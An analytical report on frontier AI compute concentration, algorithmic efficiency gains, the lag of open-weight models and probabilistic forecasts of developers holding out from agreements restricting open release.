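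The clearest example of a newcomer is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra (2024) note in *Concentrating Intelligence* that its Grok-2 model reached the top three on a leaderboard based on users' preferences within 17 months. Grok-3 was released less than two years after the company's founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can challenge the leaders.

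Few people can spend as much as Musk, however, and entry has become more expensive since then. When xAI's Colossus 1 became the largest known AI data centre in September 2024, it had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The largest known today has 15 times as many.

Other start-ups have dropped out. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in a deal that included paying $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in 2024, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy". The researchers mostly kept working, but at companies that could already afford large training runs, so the number of potential frontier developers fell.

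xAI's own position has since become harder to classify. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents by then, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone was about half of xAI's fleet at the end of 2025. SpaceX, its parent company, also rents capacity to Google. The company hasn't left the field, since it has been expanding Colossus 2 at the same time, but some of its chips now help a competitor grow. It could use them for its own models again when the contracts end.

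Meta, by contrast, has re-entered the race. It was late to large language models and long used much of its compute to recommend posts and advertisements. In 2025 it spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI, and it began signing large contracts for outside cloud capacity. Established companies with profitable businesses can therefore return years after falling behind, and Microsoft and Amazon may yet do so.

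### Does frontier AI tend towards monopoly?

Economists have a standard reason to expect concentration. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while each additional use is cheap, so the company with the most customers can have the lowest cost per customer. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that this pushes the market towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They thought shortages of talent, data and compute would strengthen this effect, and that the most advanced producers might then need to be regulated like public utilities.

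When Korinek and Vipra first wrote their paper, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. In a revision a little over a year later, they reported that sixteen laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4 on the leaderboard and that the best models had become close substitutes. Users would prefer OpenAI's top model to Anthropic's, which ranked fourth, only 57.7% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra still expected economies of scale to favour concentration, but possibly later.

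Fierce competition may lead to concentration. If rivals push prices down to running costs, sales don't pay for training, and a company can continue only while investors or a profitable parent make up the difference. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's own "optimistic" projection in December 2025 was for an operating loss of $5.2 billion before depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Investors have kept paying because they expect rapid growth. If they became more cautious, the developers with the least revenue would probably have to stop scaling first.

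*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied usage on Microsoft Azure and on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many developers. It found that the number of models and developers had grown rapidly, mainly through open-source entrants, and that the leaders changed often. No single model dominated across uses. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same ability.

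Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, also use data from OpenRouter, which they say handles just under 1% of the market. People who choose a service with hundreds of models may be unusually willing to switch between them. These studies also measure sales of model use, which is a bigger problem for judging frontier capability. A company with a good, cheap model counts as a competitor even if it trained the model with a hundredth of the leader's compute.

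Cheap open models could still affect who stays near the frontier. If the leaders lose enough customers to these models, or have to cut prices to compete with them, they will have less money for chips and may grow more slowly. Revenue figures for 2026 show little sign of this so far.

Data, as well as compute, may be a source of market power. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans separates the market for AI predictions from the markets for training data and for the data that users feed into a finished model. A company could have enough chips to train near the frontier and still lack the data to make a competitive model.

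### When the leaders run out of chips

The leaders' compute can't grow faster than the world's chip supply forever. In Epoch's illustration, the two leaders would hold all the world's AI compute after about 5.6 years, so their growth would have to slow before then. If four or five developers grew that fast, they would reach that limit sooner.

Faster chip production could put this off, but only at enormous expense. Epoch AI expects total investment in AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If investment is $1 trillion in 2027 and chips continue to improve by 49% a year per dollar, quadrupling compute every year would require more than $7 trillion of investment in 2029. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Korinek and Vipra note that no sector can outgrow the whole economy indefinitely, though they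 think advanced AI could make the economy grow much faster. The cloud companies are already close to one financial limit. In June 2026, Epoch projected that the five largest would be investing more than the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

If the leaders slow down, followers can catch up, but only if they grow faster than the leaders. If each leader begins with 10% of the world's compute, the follower that starts with a third of a leader's compute has 3.3%, and it keeps that share by tripling its compute each year, as the world does. If the leaders stop gaining share at 40% each, the follower then has a twelfth of a leader's compute, just outside the band, and will stay there if everyone grows at the same rate. If world supply and the leaders slow to 2.5-fold annual growth while the follower continues to triple, it is back inside the band after one year.

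The follower would still have to find the chips. In this case, the leaders would have 80% of the world's compute, and the follower would be competing with every other user for the remaining 20%. Its best chance might be for a leader to run short of money and give up some of its contracts, much as xAI has rented out Colossus 1.

### What growth rates mean for the size of the group

The formula also applies to a group of developers. Suppose eight followers are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, across the factor-of-ten band. If the leader grows fourfold a year and each follower grows threefold, the followers fall behind by an eighth of an order of magnitude annually, and about one of the eight drops out each year. The group keeps its size only if about one new developer a year enters the band.

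| Leader's yearly growth | Followers' yearly growth | Developer at a third of the leader's compute | Newcomers needed each year to keep eight followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | Leaves after 2.4 years | 1.8 |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | Leaves after 4.2 years | 1.0 |
| 4-fold | 3.5-fold | Leaves after 9 years | 0.5 |
| 4-fold | 4-fold | Stays at a third | 0 |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | Draws level after 6 years | 0, and the group grows |

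A follower can delay its exit by putting more of its chips into a single run. Suppose its compute grows threefold a year and the leader's grows fourfold. If the follower triples the share of its compute that goes into its largest run, and the leader doesn't, it gains 3.8 years. It can do this only once or twice before it has no chips left for experiments and customers. The leader can also shorten or lengthen the time followers stay at the frontier by changing the size of its own runs, regardless of how many chips it has.

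Growth in 2024 and 2025 suggests a split between the very top and the rest. OpenAI, Anthropic and probably Google DeepMind have grown faster than the world as a whole, and none is obviously about to leave the band. Developers outside this group must on average have grown more slowly than the world, so the lower part of the band will probably thin out over the next few years unless rich newcomers keep arriving. After that, the group would gain members only if the leaders slowed down while several followers still had the money and chips to grow faster than the leaders.

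## Does a fixed amount of training compute keep its meaning?

A developer that falls behind the largest training run can still build a better model every year, because the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model than it used to. The original GPT-4, which took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train, scores 21.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten common tests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025, scores 65.9, and Epoch estimates that its training took 3.8×10^24 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore covers GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, even though the latter scores higher.

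These scores come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which tries to measure algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4 because the index includes tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models for in early 2023. But older tests show the same pattern. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* infers from this that the compute needed for a given MMLU score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

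### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers often use effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods and data. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP gives the result that would have taken 3×10^25 FLOP a year earlier. Ho et al. (2024) found this threefold yearly gain for language models from 2012 to 2023, looking only at pre-training.

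*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a faster rate. It first puts 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Each model has an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as C − D increases, reaching 50% when they are equal. This allows comparison between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch's Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

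They then assume that a model's ability depends on its training compute F as

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family differ in size but share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

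The three families include only twelve models in total. The estimated yearly reduction in the compute requirement is fivefold for Llama, fourfold for Llama 2 and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction.

Scher uses a simpler method. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher finds the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them. The yearly fall in compute ranges from twofold at one score to 30,000-fold at another. The median is 16-fold, and the average is 57-fold using Scher's weights, which favour scores with more data.

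| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Compute needed after three years for an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5–64 | 3.7×10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 1–50 | 4.6×10^22 |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the most efficient methods | 9-fold | 3–40 | 1.4×10^22 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2–50 | 1.0×10^22 |
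| Scher, median | 16-fold | – | 2.4×10^21 |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20-fold | 2–200 | 1.3×10^21 |
| Scher, weighted average | 57-fold | – | 5.4×10^19 |

Even at the slowest of these central rates, the requirement falls from 10^25 to well under 10^24 FLOP in three years. At a sixfold rate, it falls below 10^23, the EU's rough threshold for a general-purpose model.

### Why the estimates differ

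Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress (how soon somebody can match an existing ability with less compute) from frontier progress (how much the best models improve through better methods). Catching up may be faster, because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their main calculation, but Scher includes them because developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. Scher's choice makes more sense for counting who can reach a fixed level of ability.

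However, a catch-up rate also depends on how efficiently the first model used its training compute. Grok-3 was the first model in Scher's data to score at least 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed that score with roughly a tenth of the compute, a gap too large to be explained by a week of improvement in training methods.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, raised this problem in the discussion of Scher's post. He thought the result came mostly from Grok-3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah withdrew that claim but still considered the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests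 and because test questions leak into the training data. He agreed, however, that threefold is too low an estimate for catch-up.

Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they move some of the compute from training to use. Scher compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months after the first and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, but it costs more to run because its answers are much longer.

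Scher and Shah also made forecasts. Scher expected that by 29 September 2026 some model would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score with 1.9×10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of its compute, and Shah expected about 3×10^23. The date has passed, but current scores can't settle the matter because Artificial Analysis has changed its index. On the version in use in June 2026, even the leading closed model scored only 60, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

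Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms explain most of the measured progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithms had become ten times as efficient each year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, but the two designs are fairly similar. Better training data probably accounts for much of the gain.

Some algorithmic improvements also bring larger efficiency gains at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so they don't show whether the advantage keeps growing up to the scale of a frontier run.

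How capable a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is therefore depends on the developer as well as the year. A company with poor data could use that much compute and get a much weaker model than OpenAI would.

### One budget under three definitions

Suppose a frontier training run costs $100 million today. Suppose also that each year hardware provides 1.3 times as much compute per dollar, algorithms become three times as efficient, and the leading developer triples its spending on its largest run. That growth in spending is within the range of the cost trends described earlier.

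| | Today | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the same compute | $100 million | $46 million |
| Cost of the same capability | $100 million | $1.7 million |
| Cost of a frontier run | $100 million | $2.7 billion |

The first figure is $100 million divided by 1.3^3. The second is the first divided by 3^3, and the third is $100 million multiplied by 3^3.

A developer that keeps spending $100 million a run has 2.2 times its original compute after three years, so it is above a fixed compute threshold set at today's frontier. Better algorithms bring the growth in its effective compute to 59-fold, which puts its model far above a fixed capability threshold set at the same frontier. But it has only one twenty-seventh of the leader's compute. It fell more than a factor of ten behind the leader after 2.1 years, and after three years a run with a tenth of the leader's compute costs $270 million.

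Three years from now, a newcomer with $2 million can reach today's frontier ability with less than a twentieth of today's frontier compute. It passes the fixed-capability threshold but falls far short of the other two.

The assumption about algorithms affects the cost most. With sixfold improvement a year, today's capability would cost about $210,000 after three years. With twentyfold improvement, it would cost less than $6,000. These figures leave out salaries, data, experiments and failed runs, so nobody could enter the field for $6,000. A small team could avoid some of those costs by using published methods and models.

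### Do the leaders stay ahead?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines cheaper hardware and better algorithms into one quantity, the performance a developer gets for a given investment. If i dollars buy f_h(i) operations, and b operations produce performance f_a(b), then i dollars produce performance f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time.

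This has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment brings better performance each year, which benefits the richest developers too. In the paper's illustration, a large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by a mid-sized company and eventually an individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others has.

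At the rates in the cost example, efficiency improves 3.9-fold a year (1.3 × 3), so a developer whose constant budget is s times the leader's original budget matches the leader's original model after ln(1/s)/ln(3.9) years. The delay is 1.7 years with a tenth of the budget and 3.4 years with a hundredth. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the delays fall to 11 and 22 months.

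Pilz and colleagues first assume that every developer's investment stays constant and that all benefit equally from better methods. Relaxing either assumption favours the leading developers, which have increased their spending fastest and publish less and less about their methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives another reason to expect the leaders to have better methods. Researchers have historically needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest algorithmic advances, and small developers don't have that much.

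The leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and no budget can improve much on that. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will have a similar effect on language models in general. They measure a model by its loss, its average error in predicting text, and use a published formula for how loss depends on training compute C:

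L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of compute can reduce a model's loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above that level, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

In one comparison, a "meek" developer always spends $1,000 on training, while a leader starts at $1,000 and increases spending 3.57-fold a year. Hardware improves 1.4-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold a year for both. Under these assumptions, the leader's loss is 0.12 lower after one year, and the gap peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years. It then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty.

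By the twentieth year the leader would be spending more than $100 trillion on a single run, about the world's entire yearly output. That is impossible, and if the leader stopped increasing its spending, it would lose its advantage even sooner.

Gundlach and colleagues' evidence supports only part of their argument. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (pieces of words) to run, the best came very close to the best model at any price. This shows that good models are becoming cheap to use, but not that they are becoming cheap to train. For training budgets, they had to use the number of weights as a stand-in for compute, and the gap appeared constant or even growing, though they call that data inconclusive.

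A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, shows that whether a developer with a fixed budget catches up with the leader depends on the measure. If the measure has an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, the developer always catches up eventually. If it has no limit, the gap generally closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C). The length of the tasks a model can complete has no upper limit and grows faster than log(log C), so the leader can stay ahead indefinitely on this measure.

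Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another 99.9%. They are almost equal on a one-step test, but on a 100-step task with no chance to correct mistakes, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. By that estimate, going from 99% to 99.9% takes about three million times as much, so a leader would need better methods as well as more compute.

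The ability scale that Ho and colleagues use has no upper limit either. With their value of k, a leader that triples its compute every year through higher spending pulls ahead of a developer with a fixed budget and equally good methods by 0.168 × ln(3), or about 0.18 units a year. The frontier advances by 0.55 units a year, so the developer falls about four months further behind every year.

These papers disagree about whether a developer with little money ends up close to the leader, but they agree that it eventually passes a fixed level of ability that the leaders have already reached, which is all that matters for a fixed-capability threshold. Gundlach and colleagues call the period before then a "governance window", when only a few large developers have an ability and regulators can concentrate on them. They doubt that limits on total compute, such as those based on 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP,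 would be enough to stop the ability from spreading afterwards.

### The largest run and the best model

If all developers have equally good methods, a gap in compute can be converted into a lag in ability. Suppose frontier compute grows fivefold a year and better methods make each unit of compute six times as effective, so the leader's effective compute grows 30-fold. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is then ln(10)/ln(30) years behind in ability, or about eight months. In compute alone, it is 17 months behind. The lag in ability is shorter because the developer trains with this year's methods.

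But some methods are better than others, even within one company. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has an ability of 2.09 and GPT-5, released about six months later, has 2.65, a difference about as large as the frontier's progress in a year. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute to train. Epoch's database lists almost equal compute figures for the two models, but the one for GPT-4.5 is rough. With k at 0.168, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to reach GPT-5's ability through scale alone.

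For GPT-5, OpenAI instead used a smaller model and put more compute into post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. OpenAI had reasons to be dissatisfied with size alone. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern of earlier GPT releases, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. Epoch expected GPT-5 to be an exception and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again.

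The same mismatch exists between companies. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, took an estimated 7.6 times as much compute as GPT-5. Its ability score is 2.51, lower than GPT-5's and equal to that of OpenAI's older o3. In August 2025, OpenAI was therefore ahead of xAI in ability, even though xAI had the largest run and OpenAI was near the edge of the factor-of-ten band.

Distillation can narrow the gap further without comparable compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute.

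### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several open-weight developers use far less compute than the leaders, so they are a good test of how closely ability follows compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used about a seventeenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute. If its methods were equally good, the growth rates above would put it about ten months behind, but most measured lags are shorter.

| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag of the best open-weight models |
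|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General index | 3.4 months, for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, most of 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
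| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

A lag usually means the time since a closed model first scored as high as the open one does now. This can make the open model look closer to the top than it is, because top scores rise in jumps and an open model can match a recent closed one while still being a whole jump behind the newest. When yaroslavvb collected the data, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, which matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The same problem may affect Epoch's four-month lag, which Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson published in May 2026. They also reported an average gap of 8 points, and at the usual 14 points a year, the top score takes nearly seven months to rise that far.

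The size of the gap also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models* (2026) finds a gap almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, as on public ones. This may be because some developers tune their models to the public tests. Part of the difference may also come from the outside companies that host the open models for private testing, since some run them less well than the original developer would.

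The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the two open-weight models are much cheaper to run, so an attacker with little money may gain more from them than the lag suggests.

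Later results are less clear about whether the cyber gap is still shrinking. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels and was far behind the leading US models. Epoch's October estimate for GLM-5.3, six to seven months, is at the upper end of AISI's July range. The tests differ, so these results don't prove that the gap has widened again.

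The general lag grew from three months to four between Epoch's two measurements, which is too small a change to show a trend. The lag also isn't a direct test of the argument about meek models, because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot don't have fixed budgets. A better test would follow models that anyone can run on a personal computer, where the hardware limits the model's size. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes from such models that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year.

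All these lags are for the best open-weight models at each date. Other open-weight developers may be much further behind, and a company that keeps its weights private may have a stronger model it hasn't released.

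## How does the definition change a holdout forecast?

In the simplest holdout forecast, N developers can each train a model that an agreement would forbid them to publish, and each stays outside the agreement with probability p, whatever the others do. All of them join with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one holdout is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The definition of a frontier-capable developer determines N, the number of developers that could hold out. If each developer independently has an illustrative 5% chance (p) of holding out, the chance of at least one holdout is 46% for the twelve developers above 10^25 FLOP on Epoch's mid-2025 list, and 23% for the five within a factor of ten of the largest training run.

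| Developers counted | N | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP, mid-2025 | 2 | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, mid-2025 | 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025 | 12 | 11% | 46% | 93% |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, end of 2028, if developers multiply as fast as models | 60 | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |

When p is very small, the chance of a holdout is close to N × p, so a definition that doubles the number of developers nearly doubles that chance. When p is 20%, a holdout is more likely than not even with only the five developers near the frontier, so the choice of definition matters less.

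### Restraint as a weakest link

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, which everyone enjoys no matter who pays for them. They usually assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, so any member can limit the total. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides. A correction to the paper (Hirshleifer, 1985) wrote the weakest-link rule as X = min x_i, where X is the amount the community gets and x_i is the amount member i contributes.

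Restraint over open release follows the weakest-link rule. If developer i withholds a certain ability for x_i months, anyone can download a model with that ability after min x_i months. For people who want open models, the same releases follow the best-shot rule, because everyone can use the best model that anyone publishes.

In theory, people should be least tempted to leave the effort to others under the weakest-link rule and most tempted under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players who moved in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it. This is some reason to doubt that p is constant. A developer has a stronger reason to hold back if it knows its release would undo everyone else's restraint than if its release would make little difference. But if it expects another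 developer to release anyway, its own restraint achieves nothing. That expectation becomes more reasonable as the number of developers grows, so p may rise with N.

The formula appears in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider N agents who could each take some action alone and who each want to take it only if it benefits the world. Nobody knows the action's true value, so each agent relies on an estimate with a random error. If the action is harmful, p is the chance that an agent's error is large enough to make it look beneficial. Whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic agent, whose estimate tends to be further from the truth when there are more agents. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

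If the errors follow a normal distribution and the harm is as large as their standard deviation, p is 16%. The chance that at least one agent acts mistakenly is then about 50% with four agents and 87% with twelve. A p of 5% corresponds to a harm of about 1.6 standard deviations.

In this model, p depends on how clear the evidence is. If joint testing halved the typical error, the same harm would equal 3.3 standard deviations of error, and p would fall from 5% to 0.05%. Sixty developers would then have only a 3% chance of producing a holdout. The drop is this large because the model assumes normally distributed errors, which makes large errors very rare. Better evidence also would not stop a developer that understands the danger and publishes for commercial reasons.

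Bostrom and colleagues also show that agents who understand the problem should demand more evidence before acting as the group grows. In their example, a lone agent should act whenever the estimated value is positive, while one of four agents should act only when the estimate exceeds one standard deviation of the error. For the harmful action above, this lowers the chance that at least one of four agents acts mistakenly from 50% to 9%. The same mathematics applies to a treaty that takes effect only if every government ratifies it, where a single overly pessimistic government can block a good agreement.

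One of their historical cases shows how N itself can be wrong. In the late 1970s, people thought that only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked it out and published it. A count of capable governments would have missed them.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that people who act alone usually do harm, and notes that the paper it criticizes concedes that the historical record doesn't support its advice to conform. This is a fair criticism of the advice, but it doesn't affect the formula, which only gives the chance that somebody acts.

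### From models to developers

The published forecasts count models, so a holdout forecast for 2028 has to convert models into developers. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year. The mid-2025 list had 33 models from twelve developers, or 2.75 each. At the same ratio, 165 models would come from 60 developers, and if each has a 5% chance of holding out, the chance of at least one holdout would be 95%. If the group near the frontier stays at five developers, the chance of a holdout in that group stays at 23%. The fixed threshold gave twice the risk of the relative one in 2025 and would give about four times the risk in 2028, even though no developer's willingness to sign has changed.

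The uncertainty in the number of models makes little difference to the forecast. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval runs from 103 to 306 models, which converts to 37 to 111 developers and gives an 85% to 99.7% chance of a holdout.

The conversion from models to developers is much weaker. The number of models is a running total, so a developer adds to it with every large model it releases, and the number of models per developer should rise over time. OpenAI released its eight models on the list over a little more than two years, or about 3.5 a year. For the total to reach 165 by the end of 2028, developers would have to release 132 more models in three and a half years. The same twelve developers could do this with no newcomers by releasing 3.1 a year each, slightly below OpenAI's pace, and the chance of a holdout would still be 46%. If the ratio only doubled, to 5.5 models per developer, there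 would be 30 developers and the chance of a holdout would be 79%.

Other trends favour newcomers. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, a 10^25 FLOP training run will cost about a quarter as much at the end of 2028 as it did in mid-2025. New entrants would probably resemble the smaller developers on the list. The five leaders made 23 of the 33 models, and the other seven made ten. Many entrants with one or two models each would hold down the average number of models per developer.

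The 95% figure is therefore close to the top of a plausible range that starts at 46%. A better forecast would have to model how companies enter and leave the field. Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as a priority for future work because it would show how competitive AI development is likely to become.

Holding the group at five developers is also an assumption. Kumar and Manning's steady figure of 14 to 16 models a year near the frontier could reflect four developers or fourteen. With their median largest-model share of about 16%, at most six developers could match the largest run, but more could be within a factor of ten of it. The chance of a holdout falls to 14% if the leaders pull further ahead and only three developers remain in the group, and rises to 37% if the group grows to nine.

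### Governments, leaders and followers

Developers under the same government don't decide independently. Of the twelve on Epoch's list, seven are American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Suppose each government decides for all its companies and stays out with a probability of 5%. The chance of at least one holdout is then 19% instead of 46%, because there are four independent decisions rather than twelve. The five developers near the frontier are all American, so the chance of a holdout among them falls from 23% to 5%.

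If governments decide instead of individual developers, there is less chance of any holdout, but holdouts would come in groups. The expected number among the twelve is 0.6 either way. When at least one developer holds out, the average number of holdouts is 3.2 if governments decide and 1.3 if developers decide independently. Reality is probably somewhere in between, since a government may sign the agreement and fail to enforce it, or stay out while some of its companies follow the rules voluntarily.

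The probability also differs between developers. A company that sells access to a leading closed model would lose customers by publishing it, while a follower can win users and attention by giving its model away. Suppose p is 2% for each of the five leaders and 20% for each of the seven followers. The chance of at least one holdout is 10% among the leaders and 81% among all twelve, so nearly all the risk in the fixed-threshold forecast comes from the followers.

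But one of the five leaders in mid-2025 was Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models. If Meta's probability is 20% and the other four are at 2%, the chance of at least one holdout among the five rises from 10% to 26%. For such a small group, a forecaster would do better to judge each company separately than to use one p for all five. This isn't possible for sixty developers, most of which nobody can name yet.

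If all five leaders have the same probability p of refusing, p must be about 45% for the chance of at least one holdout to reach 95%. A forecaster who considers a holdout near the frontier almost certain must therefore expect widespread refusal, with each leader almost as likely to stay out as to join. With sixty developers, the chance of a holdout reaches 95% if each has only a one-in-twenty chance of refusing.

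The formula gives sensible comparisons only when p covers the same period for both groups. If each developer has a 5% chance of holding out or withdrawing in any one year, the chance that at least one does so over four years is 64% for the five and 91% for the twelve.

### What would the holdout release?

The two forecasts are about different events. On Kumar and Manning's assumptions, the largest run at the end of 2028 will use about 2,000 times as much compute as a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. At their growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, that model would be more than five years behind in compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, it would be about 2.4 years behind in ability, while a model with a tenth of the largest run's compute would be about nine months behind.

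A 95% forecast for the fixed threshold could therefore come true through a release that matters little to anyone who already has access to the leading models. The sixty developers include the leading ones, but readers can't tell from the single figure how likely a release from those developers is.

Whether a trailing release matters depends on the harm. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A frontier target, such as how close the world is to human-level AI, requires watching only the largest and most expensive systems. With a fixed-capability target, such as a model that could help a novice attack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage, a developer that reaches that level three years after the leader is still a danger. In her experience, an ability that first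 required one of the world's best computing clusters often needs only a laptop's high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

She compares the situation to an imaginary world in which a bomb requires less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

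For an ability of this kind, N should be the number of developers above a fixed capability threshold. Even a fixed compute threshold undercounts them, because the compute needed to reach that capability keeps falling. After a few years, N could be much larger than the number of developers above 10^25 FLOP.

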